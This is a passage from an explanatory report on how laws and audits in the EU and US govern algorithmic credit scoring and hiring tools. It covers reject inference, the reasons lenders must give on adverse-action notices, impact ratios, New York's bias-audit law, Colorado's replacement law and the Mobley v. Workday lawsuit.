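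| Explanation of individual decisions | The user must, on request, explain the system's role and the main elements of a decision to a person whom it seriously affects | Told a patient that a score helped to send her home, possibly without mentioning asthma |

These duties do not yet apply to the listed uses. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus moved the date to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reported that the amendment took effect on 27 July 2026. For high-risk AI built into products that already have EU safety rules, the duties start on 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

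The Act has a grace period for systems that are already on the market when the duties begin. In general, the rules apply to these systems only if their design later changes significantly, so a bank that keeps the same credit model for years could go on using it without meeting the new requirements. The start date of the right to an explanation is less clear, because that right is in a separate chapter of the Act but applies only to systems on the high-risk list.

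The amendment may help auditors because, according to Orrick, it extends the legal basis for processing certain personal data to detect bias. A lender that can't use data on ethnicity, for example, would struggle to check whether its reviewers and its model together treat ethnic groups differently.

### Whether the oversight duty would work

The Act's oversight duty covers some of what a reviewer needs. It requires reviewers to have authority and training, and it names automation bias. Suppliers must enable reviewers to remain aware of this bias, interpret the model's output correctly and decide not to follow it.

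The professionals in Gaudeul's experiment already had much of this, including a warning about discrimination, but still followed the discriminatory model as often as the fair one. EU Policy Lab (2025), which publishes policy research for the Commission, concluded from the experiment that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it.

A bank or employer could therefore have a trained reviewer, a clear interface and an override button, and still catch few errors. The Act requires oversight to be effective, but it doesn't expressly require anyone to measure how many errors reviewers catch. An organisation could measure this by mixing cases with known errors into the reviewers' normal work and counting how many they correct. It would also have to count how many correct recommendations they reverse, since a reviewer who rejects every recommendation would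 catch every error.

For the asthma rule, the data-governance duty looks more promising than the oversight duty, because it applies to people who have time to think, before any patient is at risk. But it would not have been enough on its own, because people who knew about the gap in the pneumonia records could not tell from that alone which patients were in danger.

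## Credit decisions and the duty to give reasons

A US lender that refuses a loan must tell the applicant its main reasons. The applicant might therefore spot a wrong rule that the lender's developers and reviewers missed. The chance of this depends on what the law requires the lender to disclose and how the lender picks the reasons.

### Guessing how refused applicants would have repaid

Lenders see repayment only on the loans they made, so their records have selective labels. They call the attempt to fill in the missing outcomes *reject inference*.

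The methods differ mainly in what they assume about approved and refused applicants with the same recorded features. If the two groups would have defaulted at the same rate, the unknown outcomes are *missing at random*. But a loan officer may have refused some people for unrecorded reasons, such as an evasive answer about a job. The outcomes are then *missing not at random*, and the refused applicants were probably worse risks than their records suggest.

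Suppose 200 applicants have similar predicted risks. The lender approved 140, of whom 14 defaulted, and refused 60. Unknown to the lender, 18 of those 60 would have defaulted, so the true rate is 32 out of 200, or 16%. The table shows what each method would estimate:

| Method | What the lender does | Main assumption | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved loans only | Ignores the refused applicants | Outcomes are missing at random | 10% |
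| Reweighting, or augmentation | Counts each approved loan 200/140, or 1.43, times | Outcomes are missing at random within each band of scores | 10% |
| Extrapolation | Uses a model of the approved loans to predict outcomes for refused applicants, then refits it on everyone | The pattern among approved loans continues among refused applicants | 10% |
| Parcelling | Assigns defaults to refused applicants at a rate the modeller chooses, here twice the approved rate | The modeller chose the right rate | 13% |
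| Other debts | Checks whether refused applicants defaulted elsewhere, as 15 of the 60 did here | People who default on other debts would have defaulted on this loan | 14.5% |

Reweighting gives more influence to bands in which the lender refused many people, but it doesn't change the estimate within a band. *An Overview on the Landscape of R Packages for Credit Scoring* (2020) recommends parcelling when outcomes are not missing at random, because it can treat refused applicants as riskier than approved ones with similar scores. However, as *RMT-Net* (2022) notes, the modeller adjusts each band's default rate, so the result depends partly on the modeller's opinion.

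Another approach, Heckman's two-stage model, estimates approval and default together and allows unrecorded factors to affect both. It usually assumes these factors follow a bell curve. It works best when something affected approval but not repayment, such as head office telling branches to lend more one month.

The evidence that reject inference helps is weak. *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) reports that empirical studies have found little sign that the established methods improve scorecards. *Réintégration des refusés en Credit Scoring* (2019) found that augmentation and parcelling performed sometimes slightly better and sometimes slightly worse than a model fitted only to approved loans. *Towards a Better Microcredit Decision* (2022) cites a study in which reweighting did not really help but extrapolation significantly improved results.

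Theory would predict small gains from reject inference. If outcomes are missing at random and the model has the right form, fitting it to approved loans already gives the right answer on average. If outcomes are not missing at random, the correction depends on an assumption that the lender can't test with its own records. The lender could test it with data on applicants' other debts, but *Deep Generative Models for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) points out that buying such data from credit bureaus is unrealistic for some lenders.

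### Less accurate scores for people with thin files

Researchers with credit-bureau data can track how refused applicants repay other loans. In *How Costly is Noise?*, Blattner and Nelson (2021) combined the credit reports of 50 million US consumers with property, marketing and lender data. They counted a mortgage applicant as a defaulter if she fell at least 90 days behind on a credit card, car loan or home-equity loan within two years of applying. More than 90% of applicants had at least one loan on file, so this measure covered nearly everyone the lenders refused.

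The researchers then tested VantageScore 3.0, a widely used credit score. Its AUC was 7% lower for minority applicants than for others, and 9% lower for the poorest quarter of applicants than for the rest.

An inflexible scoring formula could have caused this gap, since US law bars lenders from using race in a credit model. To test this, Blattner and Nelson trained their own models on 364,979 applicants, including boosted trees with 219 features. Neither training a separate model for each group nor giving minority applicants more weight narrowed the gap much.

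Differences in the contents of credit files, such as having few loans, a short history or past defaults, mattered more and accounted for about half the gap. The rest was concentrated among people with no recorded default. Some of their lenders may not report missed payments, or their defaults may be harder to predict from any data.

A less accurate score can cost a good borrower a loan even if it is right on average. A lender that knows a score is noisy should rely on it less and assume that the applicant is closer to average:

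estimate = average + w × (score − average)

w = V / (V + N)

The lender's estimate moves from the average toward the applicant's score by a fraction w = V / (V + N), where V is the variance of true creditworthiness and N is the variance of the noise in the score. Suppose the average is 600, the lender approves estimates above 640, and V equals N for most applicants, so w is 0.5. An applicant who scores 700 gets an estimate of 650 and is approved. Blattner and Nelson estimated that the noise in minority applicants' scores had a standard deviation 2.2 times as large as for others. For them, w falls to 1 / (1 + 2.2²), or about 0.17, so a score of 700 gives an estimate of 617 and the lender refuses the loan. If the average were above the approval cutoff, noise would instead help bad risks get loans.

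In the researchers' simulations, making scores equally precise for both groups cut the gap in approval rates by up to half. This is closer to an upper limit than a forecast, because nobody can instantly give an applicant a ten-year credit history. The researchers also had to infer race from names and addresses. Still, their results suggest that a readable model would not solve this problem, since there may be no absurd rule to find. The problem can also perpetuate itself, because people who can't borrow don't build the repayment record that would make their scores more precise.

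More flexible models can also shift loans between groups. Blattner and Nelson cite a warning from Fuster and colleagues that machine learning can reduce approval rates for disadvantaged groups. Suppose two groups each have 100 applicants, and every applicant has either a 5% or a 14% risk of default. The first group has 20 of the riskier applicants and the second has 50. A simple model that can't distinguish the riskier applicants from the rest estimates everyone's risk at about 8%, so a lender with a limit of 10% approves them all. A more flexible model can distinguish them, so the lender refuses 20 people in the first group and 50 in the second.

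If the 14% is correct, the flexible model is more accurate and the lender will have fewer defaults. But if it comes from distorted records, a test set with the same distortion will show the same improvement in accuracy.

### Picking the reasons from a scorecard

The duty to give reasons comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) of 1974 and Regulation B, which implements it. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) is the main federal agency responsible for both. A lender has 30 days from receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses, it must give the specific, principal reasons, or tell the applicant how to get them. It can't just say that the applicant's score was too low.

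Under the CFPB's official commentary on the regulation, *Comment for 1002.9*, the reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender scored, and the lender may not leave out any principal reason. Listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant. The lender doesn't need to explain how or why a factor counted against her, so it may write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence".

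The commentary allows two methods for choosing reasons from a scorecard, and any other method that gives similar results. Both identify the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below an average. One uses the average for applicants who scored at or just above the pass mark, and the other uses the average for all applicants.

The loan applicant from the first section had two missed payments, spent 40% of her income on debt and had held her job for three years. Suppose the lender's card starts at 100 points, subtracts 17 for each missed payment and 7 for each tenth of income spent on debt, and adds 3 for each year in the job. The pass mark is 54. She scores 47:

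| Factor | Her points | Average just above the pass mark | Difference | Average for all applicants | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | −34 | −17 | −17 | −9 | −25 |
| Income spent on debt | −28 | −35 | +7 | −21 | −7 |
| Years in job | +9 | +9 | 0 | +18 | −9 |
| Total, including the starting 100 | 47 | 57 | −10 | 88 | −41 |

With the first method, the notice would give missed payments as the only reason. With the second, it could also list her length of employment and her debt, in that order. Both notices would be truthful, but she could not learn from the first notice that three more years in her job would have raised her score to 56 and got her the loan.

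### Reasons from an attribution method

A lender with an opaque model has no list of points to compare, so it may use an attribution method such as SHAP. On a simple scorecard, SHAP gives the same differences as the table if it treats the features as independent. The lender must still choose a comparison group, although that choice may be hidden in the software's settings.

The choice becomes harder to interpret when features act together. Suppose a boosted-tree model predicts a 30% risk for applicants who have both missed a payment and recently changed jobs, and 10% for everyone else. Removing either feature would lower an applicant's predicted risk from 30% to 10%. At a lender where a tenth of applicants have each feature, and the two are unrelated, SHAP attributes 9.9 percentage points to each. At a second lender, which serves new graduates, eight in ten applicants might have recently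 changed jobs. If nothing else differs, SHAP attributes 16.2 points to the missed payment and only 2.2 to the job change. The second lender might therefore leave the job change off the notice, even though the model and the applicant are the same.

Correlated features also create a legal problem, because some versions of SHAP attribute part of a prediction to a feature the model does not use, as in the inhaler example. A lender that listed such a feature on a notice would break the rule that reasons must be factors it actually scored. Treating features as independent avoids this, but requires running the model on combinations of feature values that no real applicant has.

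A language model's written reasons could be worse. In the earlier example, a sentence about religion changed how Claude Sonnet 4 judged an applicant's debt ratio. A notice copied from the model's reasoning would have given the debt ratio as the reason.

### Whether a truthful reason would expose a wrong rule

Applicants who are approved because of a wrong rule don't get a refusal notice. Suppose a lender used to approve people with a recent bankruptcy only when the branch manager knew that their families would help them repay. Its records would show bankrupt borrowers repaying well but would not mention their families. A model trained on those records could add points for bankruptcy, much as the pneumonia model treated asthma as a sign of low risk. It would then approve bankrupt applicants who have no such help, and some would end up with debts they couldn't repay. Refused applicants without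 a bankruptcy wouldn't get the extra points, but because few people go bankrupt, they would score only slightly below average on this factor, and their notices would list other factors.

If a wrong rule lowers the score, the notice is more likely to name the factor. But an applicant who reads "length of residence" can't tell whether she lost points for moving too recently or for staying too long. She also can't compare her notice with anyone else's. The errors she is most likely to spot are factual ones, such as a missed payment that belongs to another person.

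A regulator can collect thousands of notices and compare the stated reasons between groups. If one factor appeared as a principal reason twice as often for Black applicants as for White applicants with similar repayment records, the regulator would have grounds to investigate it. The comparison is reliable only if the stated reasons are accurate.

Earnest, a student-loan company, gave some rejected applicants inaccurate reasons, according to the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, which set out the office's allegations and the settlement terms. Earnest's model for refinancing student loans used the *cohort default rate*, the average rate at which former students of the applicant's college default. The office alleged that this feature penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than White ones. When employees refused an application by hand, they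 chose reasons from a drop-down menu, and some versions of the menu did not include all the educational features. If the true reason was missing, employees chose a different one.

Earnest later used a model to generate the reasons automatically. When that model failed to produce a reason, an employee had to work out why the lending model had refused the applicant, but could not see how it had reached that result. An applicant refused because of her college might therefore never have found out.

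The press release announcing the settlement, *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025), described the case as one about AI models. But the refinancing model was originally a scorecard, and people had chosen its features and weights because they expected them to predict default. Anyone at Earnest with access to the card could have seen that it used the cohort default rate. Being able to read the card was little help if, as the attorney general's office alleged, Earnest never tested its models for disparate impact, meaning a neutral practice that disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification.

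The office also alleged that Earnest designed a second model, for new student loans, at least partly to replicate its earlier refinancing decisions. If so, the model's labels recorded the company's past judgements rather than borrowers' repayment.

Earnest denied the allegations but paid $2.5 million and agreed to stop using the cohort default rate and school rankings. It also agreed to test its models for discrimination every year, record each prediction and how it was used, and adopt methods that ensure its lending models are interpretable and its stated reasons are correct. The records must include whether approved borrowers later defaulted, but the settlement does not require Earnest to find out how refused applicants would have done.

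### Changes in US federal rules

The CFPB has withdrawn its guidance on algorithmic refusals, but the duty to give reasons remains. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) addressed refusals based on complex algorithms, and the CFPB later summarised its position by stating that complexity does not excuse a lender from giving reasons. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) added that lenders may not tick the closest reason on a sample form if it is inaccurate. For example, a lender whose algorithm refused someone because of her profession probably could not write "insufficient projected income".

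The CFPB withdrew both circulars on May 12, 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. The effect was limited because the circulars' main points came from the statute, the regulation and the commentary, and the second circular stated that such documents impose no legal requirements. Lenders have lost some worked examples and a signal that the agency intended to enforce the rules against them.

The CFPB issued a final rule, effective July 21, 2026, that removes references to disparate impact from Regulation B. The regulation had included this "effects test" since 1977, according to the NCLC, a consumer-law organisation that criticised the change. The CFPB now reads ECOA's ban on discrimination "on the basis of" race, sex and other characteristics as not covering unintentional effects. It adopted the rule as proposed, although most of the roughly 64,500 comments opposed it, according to the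 law firm Husch Blackwell in *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*.

The change most affects cases where a model learned a wrong rule from its records, because such errors are usually unintentional. Under the old test, a regulator could challenge a feature such as the cohort default rate by showing its effects, without proving intent to discriminate. Under the new rule, a lender could satisfy the duty to give reasons by truthfully naming that feature in its notice, and could then keep using the feature without violating ECOA.

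KPMG (2026) noted that the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages, and state laws on disparate impact are unchanged. California, Massachusetts and New Jersey keep strict rules, according to American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot*. In the Earnest case, Massachusetts had argued that using the cohort default rate violated ECOA and was also an unfair practice under state law, a claim that does not depend on ECOA.

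The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organisations sued the CFPB over the rule on May 27, 2026, arguing that the agency had exceeded its authority, Consumer Finance Monitor reported.

On April 17, 2026, three federal regulators replaced the 2011 guidance on how banks should manage the risks of their models. The new guidance, which the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) summarises, covers how banks should develop, test and monitor models, including ones they buy from vendors. It is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It sets no enforceable standards, and regulators will not criticise a bank for departing from it. The OCC, which supervises national banks, also rescinded its 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models.

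The guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents, which the regulators called novel and rapidly evolving. They plan to ask banks and others for information about AI. The consultancy Patomak reads the guidance as still covering other types of AI, which would include the boosted trees that many lenders use. But it would not cover a language model used to assess loan applications, even though language models are among the hardest tools to interpret. The guidance's definition of a model also excludes fixed rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them, so it might not cover Earnest's rule, used until June 2023, of automatically refusing applicants without at least a green card.

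### What European applicants can ask for

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) bars organisations, with some exceptions, from using automated means alone to make decisions that significantly affect people. Where organisations do make such decisions, people have a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The EU's Court of Justice has interpreted both protections in cases about credit scores. Both already apply, unlike the EU AI Act's main duties for credit scoring.

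The first case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency. After a bank refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA about the data behind her score. SCHUFA gave her the score and a general outline of its method, but withheld the details and weights as trade secrets. It argued that it only supplied scores and that the banks made the decisions.

In December 2023, the court ruled that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. Had the court ruled otherwise, the agency would have owed the applicant no explanation, and the bank could not have given one because it didn't know how the agency had calculated the score. The ruling makes it harder for a bank to avoid the law by having an employee sign off on whatever the score implies. It is less clear what happens when a score is one of several important factors.

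The second case was about how much an agency has to explain. An Austrian mobile-phone company refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. In February 2025, the court ruled that she was entitled to a concise, intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result.

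This is close to a counterfactual explanation, and it can tell an applicant more than a US notice does. The loan applicant above could learn that one missed payment instead of two would have raised her score from 47 to 64. In the bankruptcy example, it could reveal that a bankruptcy would have improved an applicant's score, which anyone would find strange. But the agency would have little reason to choose that change over the many others it could report.

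A regulator or judge may be able to see more. The court ruled that a company that claims an explanation would reveal trade secrets must give the disputed information to the data-protection authority or the court handling the case, which then decides how much the applicant may see. An official who received the bankruptcy scorecard could find the extra points in minutes. With a boosted-tree model, the official would need to test the model or have an expert do so, and would still have to think to check how it treats bankruptcy.

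## Hiring tools and tests for group differences

A US lender must give reasons for refusing a loan, but employers generally don't have to explain why they rejected a job applicant. Outsiders therefore check hiring tools mostly by comparing how different groups of applicants fare. These comparisons can reveal large disparities, but they miss a harmful rule that affects the measured groups equally.

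### What hiring models predict

Employers want to know who would do a job well, but developers have to train hiring models on a proxy label that the employer recorded:

| Label | What it measures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Past recruiters' choices | Who got an interview or an offer | Repeats any mistake or prejudice the recruiters shared |
| Performance ratings | What supervisors thought of the people hired | Mixes the quality of the work with the supervisor's opinion of the person |
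| Tenure | How long employees stayed | Depends on how the employer treated them, and good staff may leave for better jobs |

Tenure can mislead in the same way as the pneumonia deaths, even though it looks the most objective of the three. Suppose a warehouse sets shifts that clash with school hours, and half of the mothers it hires leave within a year, compared with a quarter of other staff. A model trained on tenure would correctly predict that mothers leave sooner, and an employer who followed it would hire fewer of them. The shifts caused the difference, but the training records contain no information about shifts.

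Ratings and tenure are also selective labels, because they exist only for people the firm hired.

Some tools instead measure how closely an application matches a vacancy. The software company Workday offers two, Candidate Skills Match and Spotlight, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), a blog summary of court filings. A good match is also only a proxy for ability, since an able applicant may describe her experience in different words from the job advertisement.

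### Amazon's abandoned tool

Jeffrey Dastin of Reuters interviewed people familiar with Amazon's hiring software for *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (2018). He reported that a team at Amazon began building the software in 2014 to rate applicants from one to five stars. The team trained its models on résumés that people, mostly men, had sent to the company over ten years.

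By 2015, the company had realised that the software did not treat men and women equally when rating candidates for technical jobs. It marked down résumés that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges. It also favoured verbs more common on men's résumés, such as "executed" and "captured". Engineers made the models neutral towards the terms they had found, but could not rule out that the models would discriminate in other ways.

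Amazon disbanded the team by the start of 2017. The company said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but Dastin's sources said they had looked at its recommendations. Some later summaries go further than the original report, such as ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’*, which describes the tool as methodically filtering out women's CVs.

The small number of women among the applicants would not by itself explain why Amazon's models penalized the word "women's", though people often blame it. If Amazon had hired 10% of the men and 10% of equally qualified women, the word would not have helped to predict who got hired, however few women applied. Either the company had hired women less often than similar men, or the models scored résumés higher for resembling those of earlier applicants, who were mostly men.

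### Language models and altered résumés

Researchers now test language models with pairs of résumés that differ only in a name or another signal of race or sex. The results conflict even on which groups the models favour.

In *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (2024), Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan tested three embedding models, which turn each text into a list of numbers so that software can measure how similar two texts are. They used the models to compare more than 500 résumés with more than 500 job descriptions in nine occupations. The models significantly favoured White-associated names in 85.1% of tests and female-associated names in only 11.1%.

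In *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models*, An, Huang and colleagues (2025) asked five chat models to score about 361,000 résumés with randomly assigned identities. The models gave women higher scores than similar men, but gave Black men lower scores. At a given cut-off, the bias could change a candidate's chance of being hired by about one to three percentage points.

Later studies found a preference for Black candidates as well as for women. These include the experiments in which Karvonen and Marks reduced the gaps by changing the models' internal values, and the study of 29 models, which also found a penalty for disability.

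The figures are hard to compare directly. The 85.1% is the share of statistical tests in which White names came out ahead, so it doesn't measure how many more White applicants an employer would interview. The type of model may also matter. An embedding model measures similarity between texts, while a chat model rates a candidate, and its developers may have trained it to avoid prejudice against certain groups. An employer therefore can't safely assume that a published result applies to its own tool. It would have to test the exact model, instructions and type of job, and repeat the test when the vendor updates the model. Leaving the final choice to recruiters is a poor substitute for testing, because they tend to follow biased recommendations.

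### The impact ratio and the four-fifths rule

Altered résumés test what a model does with a particular signal. Auditors can also compare what happened to real applicants, usually with the *impact ratio*:

impact ratio = a group's selection rate ÷ the highest selection rate of any group

Suppose a tool advances 200 of 1,000 Black applicants (20%) and 300 of 1,000 White applicants (30%). The ratio for Black applicants is 0.20 / 0.30, or 0.67.

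Under the *four-fifths rule*, US enforcement agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. The tool in the example would need to advance at least 240 Black applicants to pass. The rule is not the legal standard for discrimination. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces many workplace civil-rights laws, has called it "merely a rule of thumb" (quoted in Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025, *Auditing the Audits*).

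The ratio does not show whether a gap could be due to chance. For that, statisticians divide the gap by the standard deviation they would expect if both groups had the same underlying selection rate, and often treat a result above about two as significant:

| Applicants in each group | Selection rates | Impact ratio | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20% and 30% | 0.67 | 1.6 |
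| 1,000 | 20% and 30% | 0.67 | 5.2 |
| 500,000 | 9% and 10% | 0.90 | 17 |

The first tool fails the four-fifths rule, although chance could easily explain its gap. The third passes, although chance almost certainly can't explain its gap. If the third tool had selected both groups at the higher rate, 5,000 more people would have advanced. An auditor needs both measures, and neither shows what caused a gap.

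### A harmful rule with a perfect score

Suppose a tool rejects everyone who has been out of work for more than six months. It might have learned this from recruiters who disliked employment gaps. Of 2,000 applicants, 30% are qualified, whether or not they have a gap. The tool correctly identifies the qualified people without a gap and selects all of them:

| Group | Applicants | With a gap | Selected | Selection rate |
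|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 1,000 | 200 | 240 | 24% |
| Women | 1,000 | 200 | 240 | 24% |
| Disabled applicants | 200 | 100 | 30 | 15% |
| Applicants without a disability | 1,800 | 300 | 450 | 25% |

The impact ratio for sex is 1.0, but the tool has rejected 120 of the 600 qualified applicants. For disability, the ratio is 0.6, because disabled applicants are three times as likely to have a gap. An auditor would discover this disparity only by comparing disabled applicants with the others, but employers often don't know who is disabled.

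Even a full set of comparisons might not reveal the rule. If gaps were equally common in every group, all the ratios would be 1.0, but the tool would still reject 120 qualified people. The employer would never see those people work, so its records wouldn't reveal the mistake either.

An auditor could find the rule in minutes by adding a gap to a strong résumé and resubmitting it. To learn whether the rule was justified, the employer could interview some applicants with gaps and hire the best of them. Impact ratios can still reveal a disparity without anyone having to guess its cause, but they don't measure whether the tool chooses the right people.

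### New York City's bias-audit law

New York City was the first place in the world to require companies to carry out and publish bias audits of commercial algorithms, according to *Null Compliance* (2024). Under Local Law 144, an employer may use an automated hiring or promotion tool only if an independent auditor has tested it within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection began enforcing the law on July 5, 2023, according to its guidance.

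The audit must report impact ratios for sex, race and combinations of the two, but not for age or disability. The law sets no minimum ratio. An employer whose tool scores 0.5 can publish the result and keep using the tool without breaking this law, though it may break other laws.

Some of the required figures can hide a disparity. If a tool gives scores, the auditor reports the share of each group above the median score. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, but the employer interviews only the top 20 candidates, 16 of whom are men. The published ratio of the women's rate to the men's would be 1.0, while the same ratio for interviews would be 0.25.

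Auditors may also combine data from several employers. Suppose one employer's tool selects 20% of men and 10% of women, and another's does the reverse. Each tool has a ratio of 0.5, but if the employers have equal numbers of applicants, the combined ratio is 1.0. *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026) describes a similar problem found in Stanford research, where a tool passed its audit overall while systematically screening out Black applicants.

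Gerchick's team collected every audit they could find from the law's first 16 months, 116 in total. In 53% of them, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. All of these low ratios involved race, either alone or combined with sex. *Null Compliance* had found that 96% of individual ratios were above 0.8, but the two results are compatible. If an audit reports 20 ratios and each has an independent 4% chance of falling below 0.8, there is a 56% chance that at least one will.

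Missing data made many of the ratios unreliable. In 83% of the audits, the auditors didn't know the race or sex of some applicants and left them out. Gerchick's team calculated how far this could change a group's selection rate:

lowest rate = selected ÷ (applicants + missing)

highest rate = (selected + missing) ÷ (applicants + missing)

For example, a tool might select 30% of White applicants and 270 of 1,000 Black applicants, for a ratio of 0.9. If another 500 applicants didn't state their race, the true rate for Black applicants could be from 270/1,500 (18%) to 770/1,500 (51%). The ratio could therefore be from 0.6 to 1.7.

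On this basis, 70% of the reported ratios could really have been below 0.8. The team acknowledged that this calculation relies on an unlikely assumption, that all the missing applicants belong to one group. When they assumed instead that the missing applicants had the same mix of races and sexes as the others, the figure fell to 28%.

When an employer has too few records of real applicants, the law allows an audit to use test data instead, and 16% of the audit reports did. In one case, the auditor generated applicants' scores with a random-number function, so the results did not measure how the tool treated anyone.

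### Whether New York employers comply

Few employers have published audits. *Null Compliance* found that 18 of the 391 employers it checked had posted one. Gerchick's team found audits for about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, although over 98% of these companies use software to manage applications, according to an industry report.

The rest may not have broken the law, because not all such software counts as an automated decision tool and employers have wide discretion in deciding whether theirs does. An employer that decides its tool is exempt publishes nothing, so outsiders can't distinguish it from one that ignores the law. Employers that did publish an audit often failed to keep it up to date. Of the 25 audit reports from 2023, the team could match only 13 with a report from 2024.

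In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement of the law between July 2023 and June 2025. The comptroller called enforcement "ineffective", citing inaccurate compliance reviews and poor handling of complaints, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The DCWP had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, but the comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found 17 possible violations, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026).

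According to the comptroller's summary, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the DCWP struggled to identify violations when employers didn't disclose that they used AI or didn't post an audit. Applicants often don't know that a tool has screened them, so they are unlikely to complain.

The city has agreed to adopt most of the comptroller's recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. DCI carries out these audits, so it would benefit from stricter enforcement. A separate New York City Council law, *Local Law No. 25* (2026), orders a study of how such tools affect employees.

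### Colorado's replacement law

Colorado passed a broader law in 2024 but replaced it before it took effect. The old law would have required employers to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination and to assess their tools' impact every year. The new one drops both duties, according to Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026). The governor signed the new law on May 14, 2026, and it applies to decisions made from January 1, 2027.

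The text of the new law, Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), covers automated tools that materially influence "consequential decisions" in areas including employment, lending, housing and health care. Developers must tell employers what categories of data they used to train a tool, as far as they know, and what its known limitations are. Employers must do the following:

- Before using the tool, notify applicants. A prominent public notice is enough.
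- Within 30 days of a rejection, describe the decision and the tool's role in it, and tell the applicant how to request more information.
- On request, explain how to correct wrong personal data and offer human review "to the extent commercially reasonable".

Unlike US lenders, employers don't have to list the main reasons for a rejection. If a tool rejected an applicant because of an employment gap, she might learn only that it used her work history. Her best chance would be the human review. The reviewer must be trained, have the power to overrule the tool, look at the original evidence, and know the principal factors behind the score. A reviewer who saw "employment gap" among those factors might question the rule. But the law doesn't require employers to look for such rules before anyone complains, and applicants have no right to correct the score itself.

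It is still unclear which hiring decisions the law will cover. The attorney general has proposed two definitions of "materially influence", according to National Law Review's *Colorado Seeks Input on Proposed AI Regs Ahead of Rulemaking Hearing* (2026). Under the broader one, the state would presume that a tool influenced a decision if the decision-maker saw its output and the outcome agreed with it. An employer could rebut this by showing that the decision-maker had recorded an independent judgement first. Employers would then have a legal reason to adopt a practice that also helped people correct a model's mistakes in the apartment-price experiments. The rules were still in draft at the state's hearing on October 26, 2026.

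Enforcement may start later than January. Colorado Politics reported in *Colorado lawmakers advance rewrite of 2024 law to regulate artificial intelligence* (2026) that Elon Musk's company xAI and the US Justice Department sued Colorado over the 2024 law. Jones Walker says that a court order agreed to by the parties bars the attorney general from starting enforcement for a set period. Only the attorney general can enforce the new duties, and until 2030 companies will usually get 60 days to fix a violation first. Applicants can still sue under existing discrimination law, and the court would then divide the blame between the developer and the employer.

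### Mobley v. Workday

The main US test of a vendor's responsibility is a lawsuit that Derek Mobley filed against Workday in February 2023. Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's tools and was rejected each time. No court has found that the tools discriminated against him or anyone else.

Workday argued that it could not be responsible because its customers make the hiring decisions. Judge Rita Lin ruled that Workday was not an employment agency, but that Mobley could sue it as an agent of the employers. She found it plausible that the employers had delegated some of the work of rejecting and advancing candidates to Workday, according to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026). She dismissed the claim that Workday intended to discriminate. The remaining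 claims concern disparate impact, so the plaintiffs don't have to prove intent.

On May 16, 2025, Lin provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 and over to join a collective action under federal age-discrimination law, and more than 15,000 people have joined. Mobley had to meet only a "low bar" for this provisional approval, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025). According to Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), courts examine the evidence more strictly after the two sides have exchanged documents, and employers typically ask the court to break up the collective then.

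In June 2026, Lin refused most of Workday's requests to dismiss parts of a revised complaint. She let the plaintiffs pursue a claim that the software uses signs such as employment gaps as proxies for disability. She also ruled that California's discrimination law could apply to applicants outside California, because Workday allegedly ran the screening from its headquarters there. She dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants on procedural grounds, Sellers reported. At this stage a judge decides only whether a claim can go ahead if the allegations are true. The law firm Duane Morris stressed on its podcast, *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, that this was not a ruling on the merits.

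Workday says that its technology "looks only at job qualifications, not protected traits", and that it tests its products rigorously to make sure they don't harm protected groups. Even if the first statement is true, the proxy claim could be too, because a tool that ignores disability could still penalise disabled people for employment gaps, as in the invented example.

On September 14, 2026, the plaintiffs asked Judge Lin to certify classes of applicants for claims about race, sex, age and disability. According to Black Information Network's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026), they allege that Workday trains its AI on information about employers' existing workforces, so the AI could reproduce past bias, which Workday disputes. Lin has not certified any class, though some news reports already call the case a class action.

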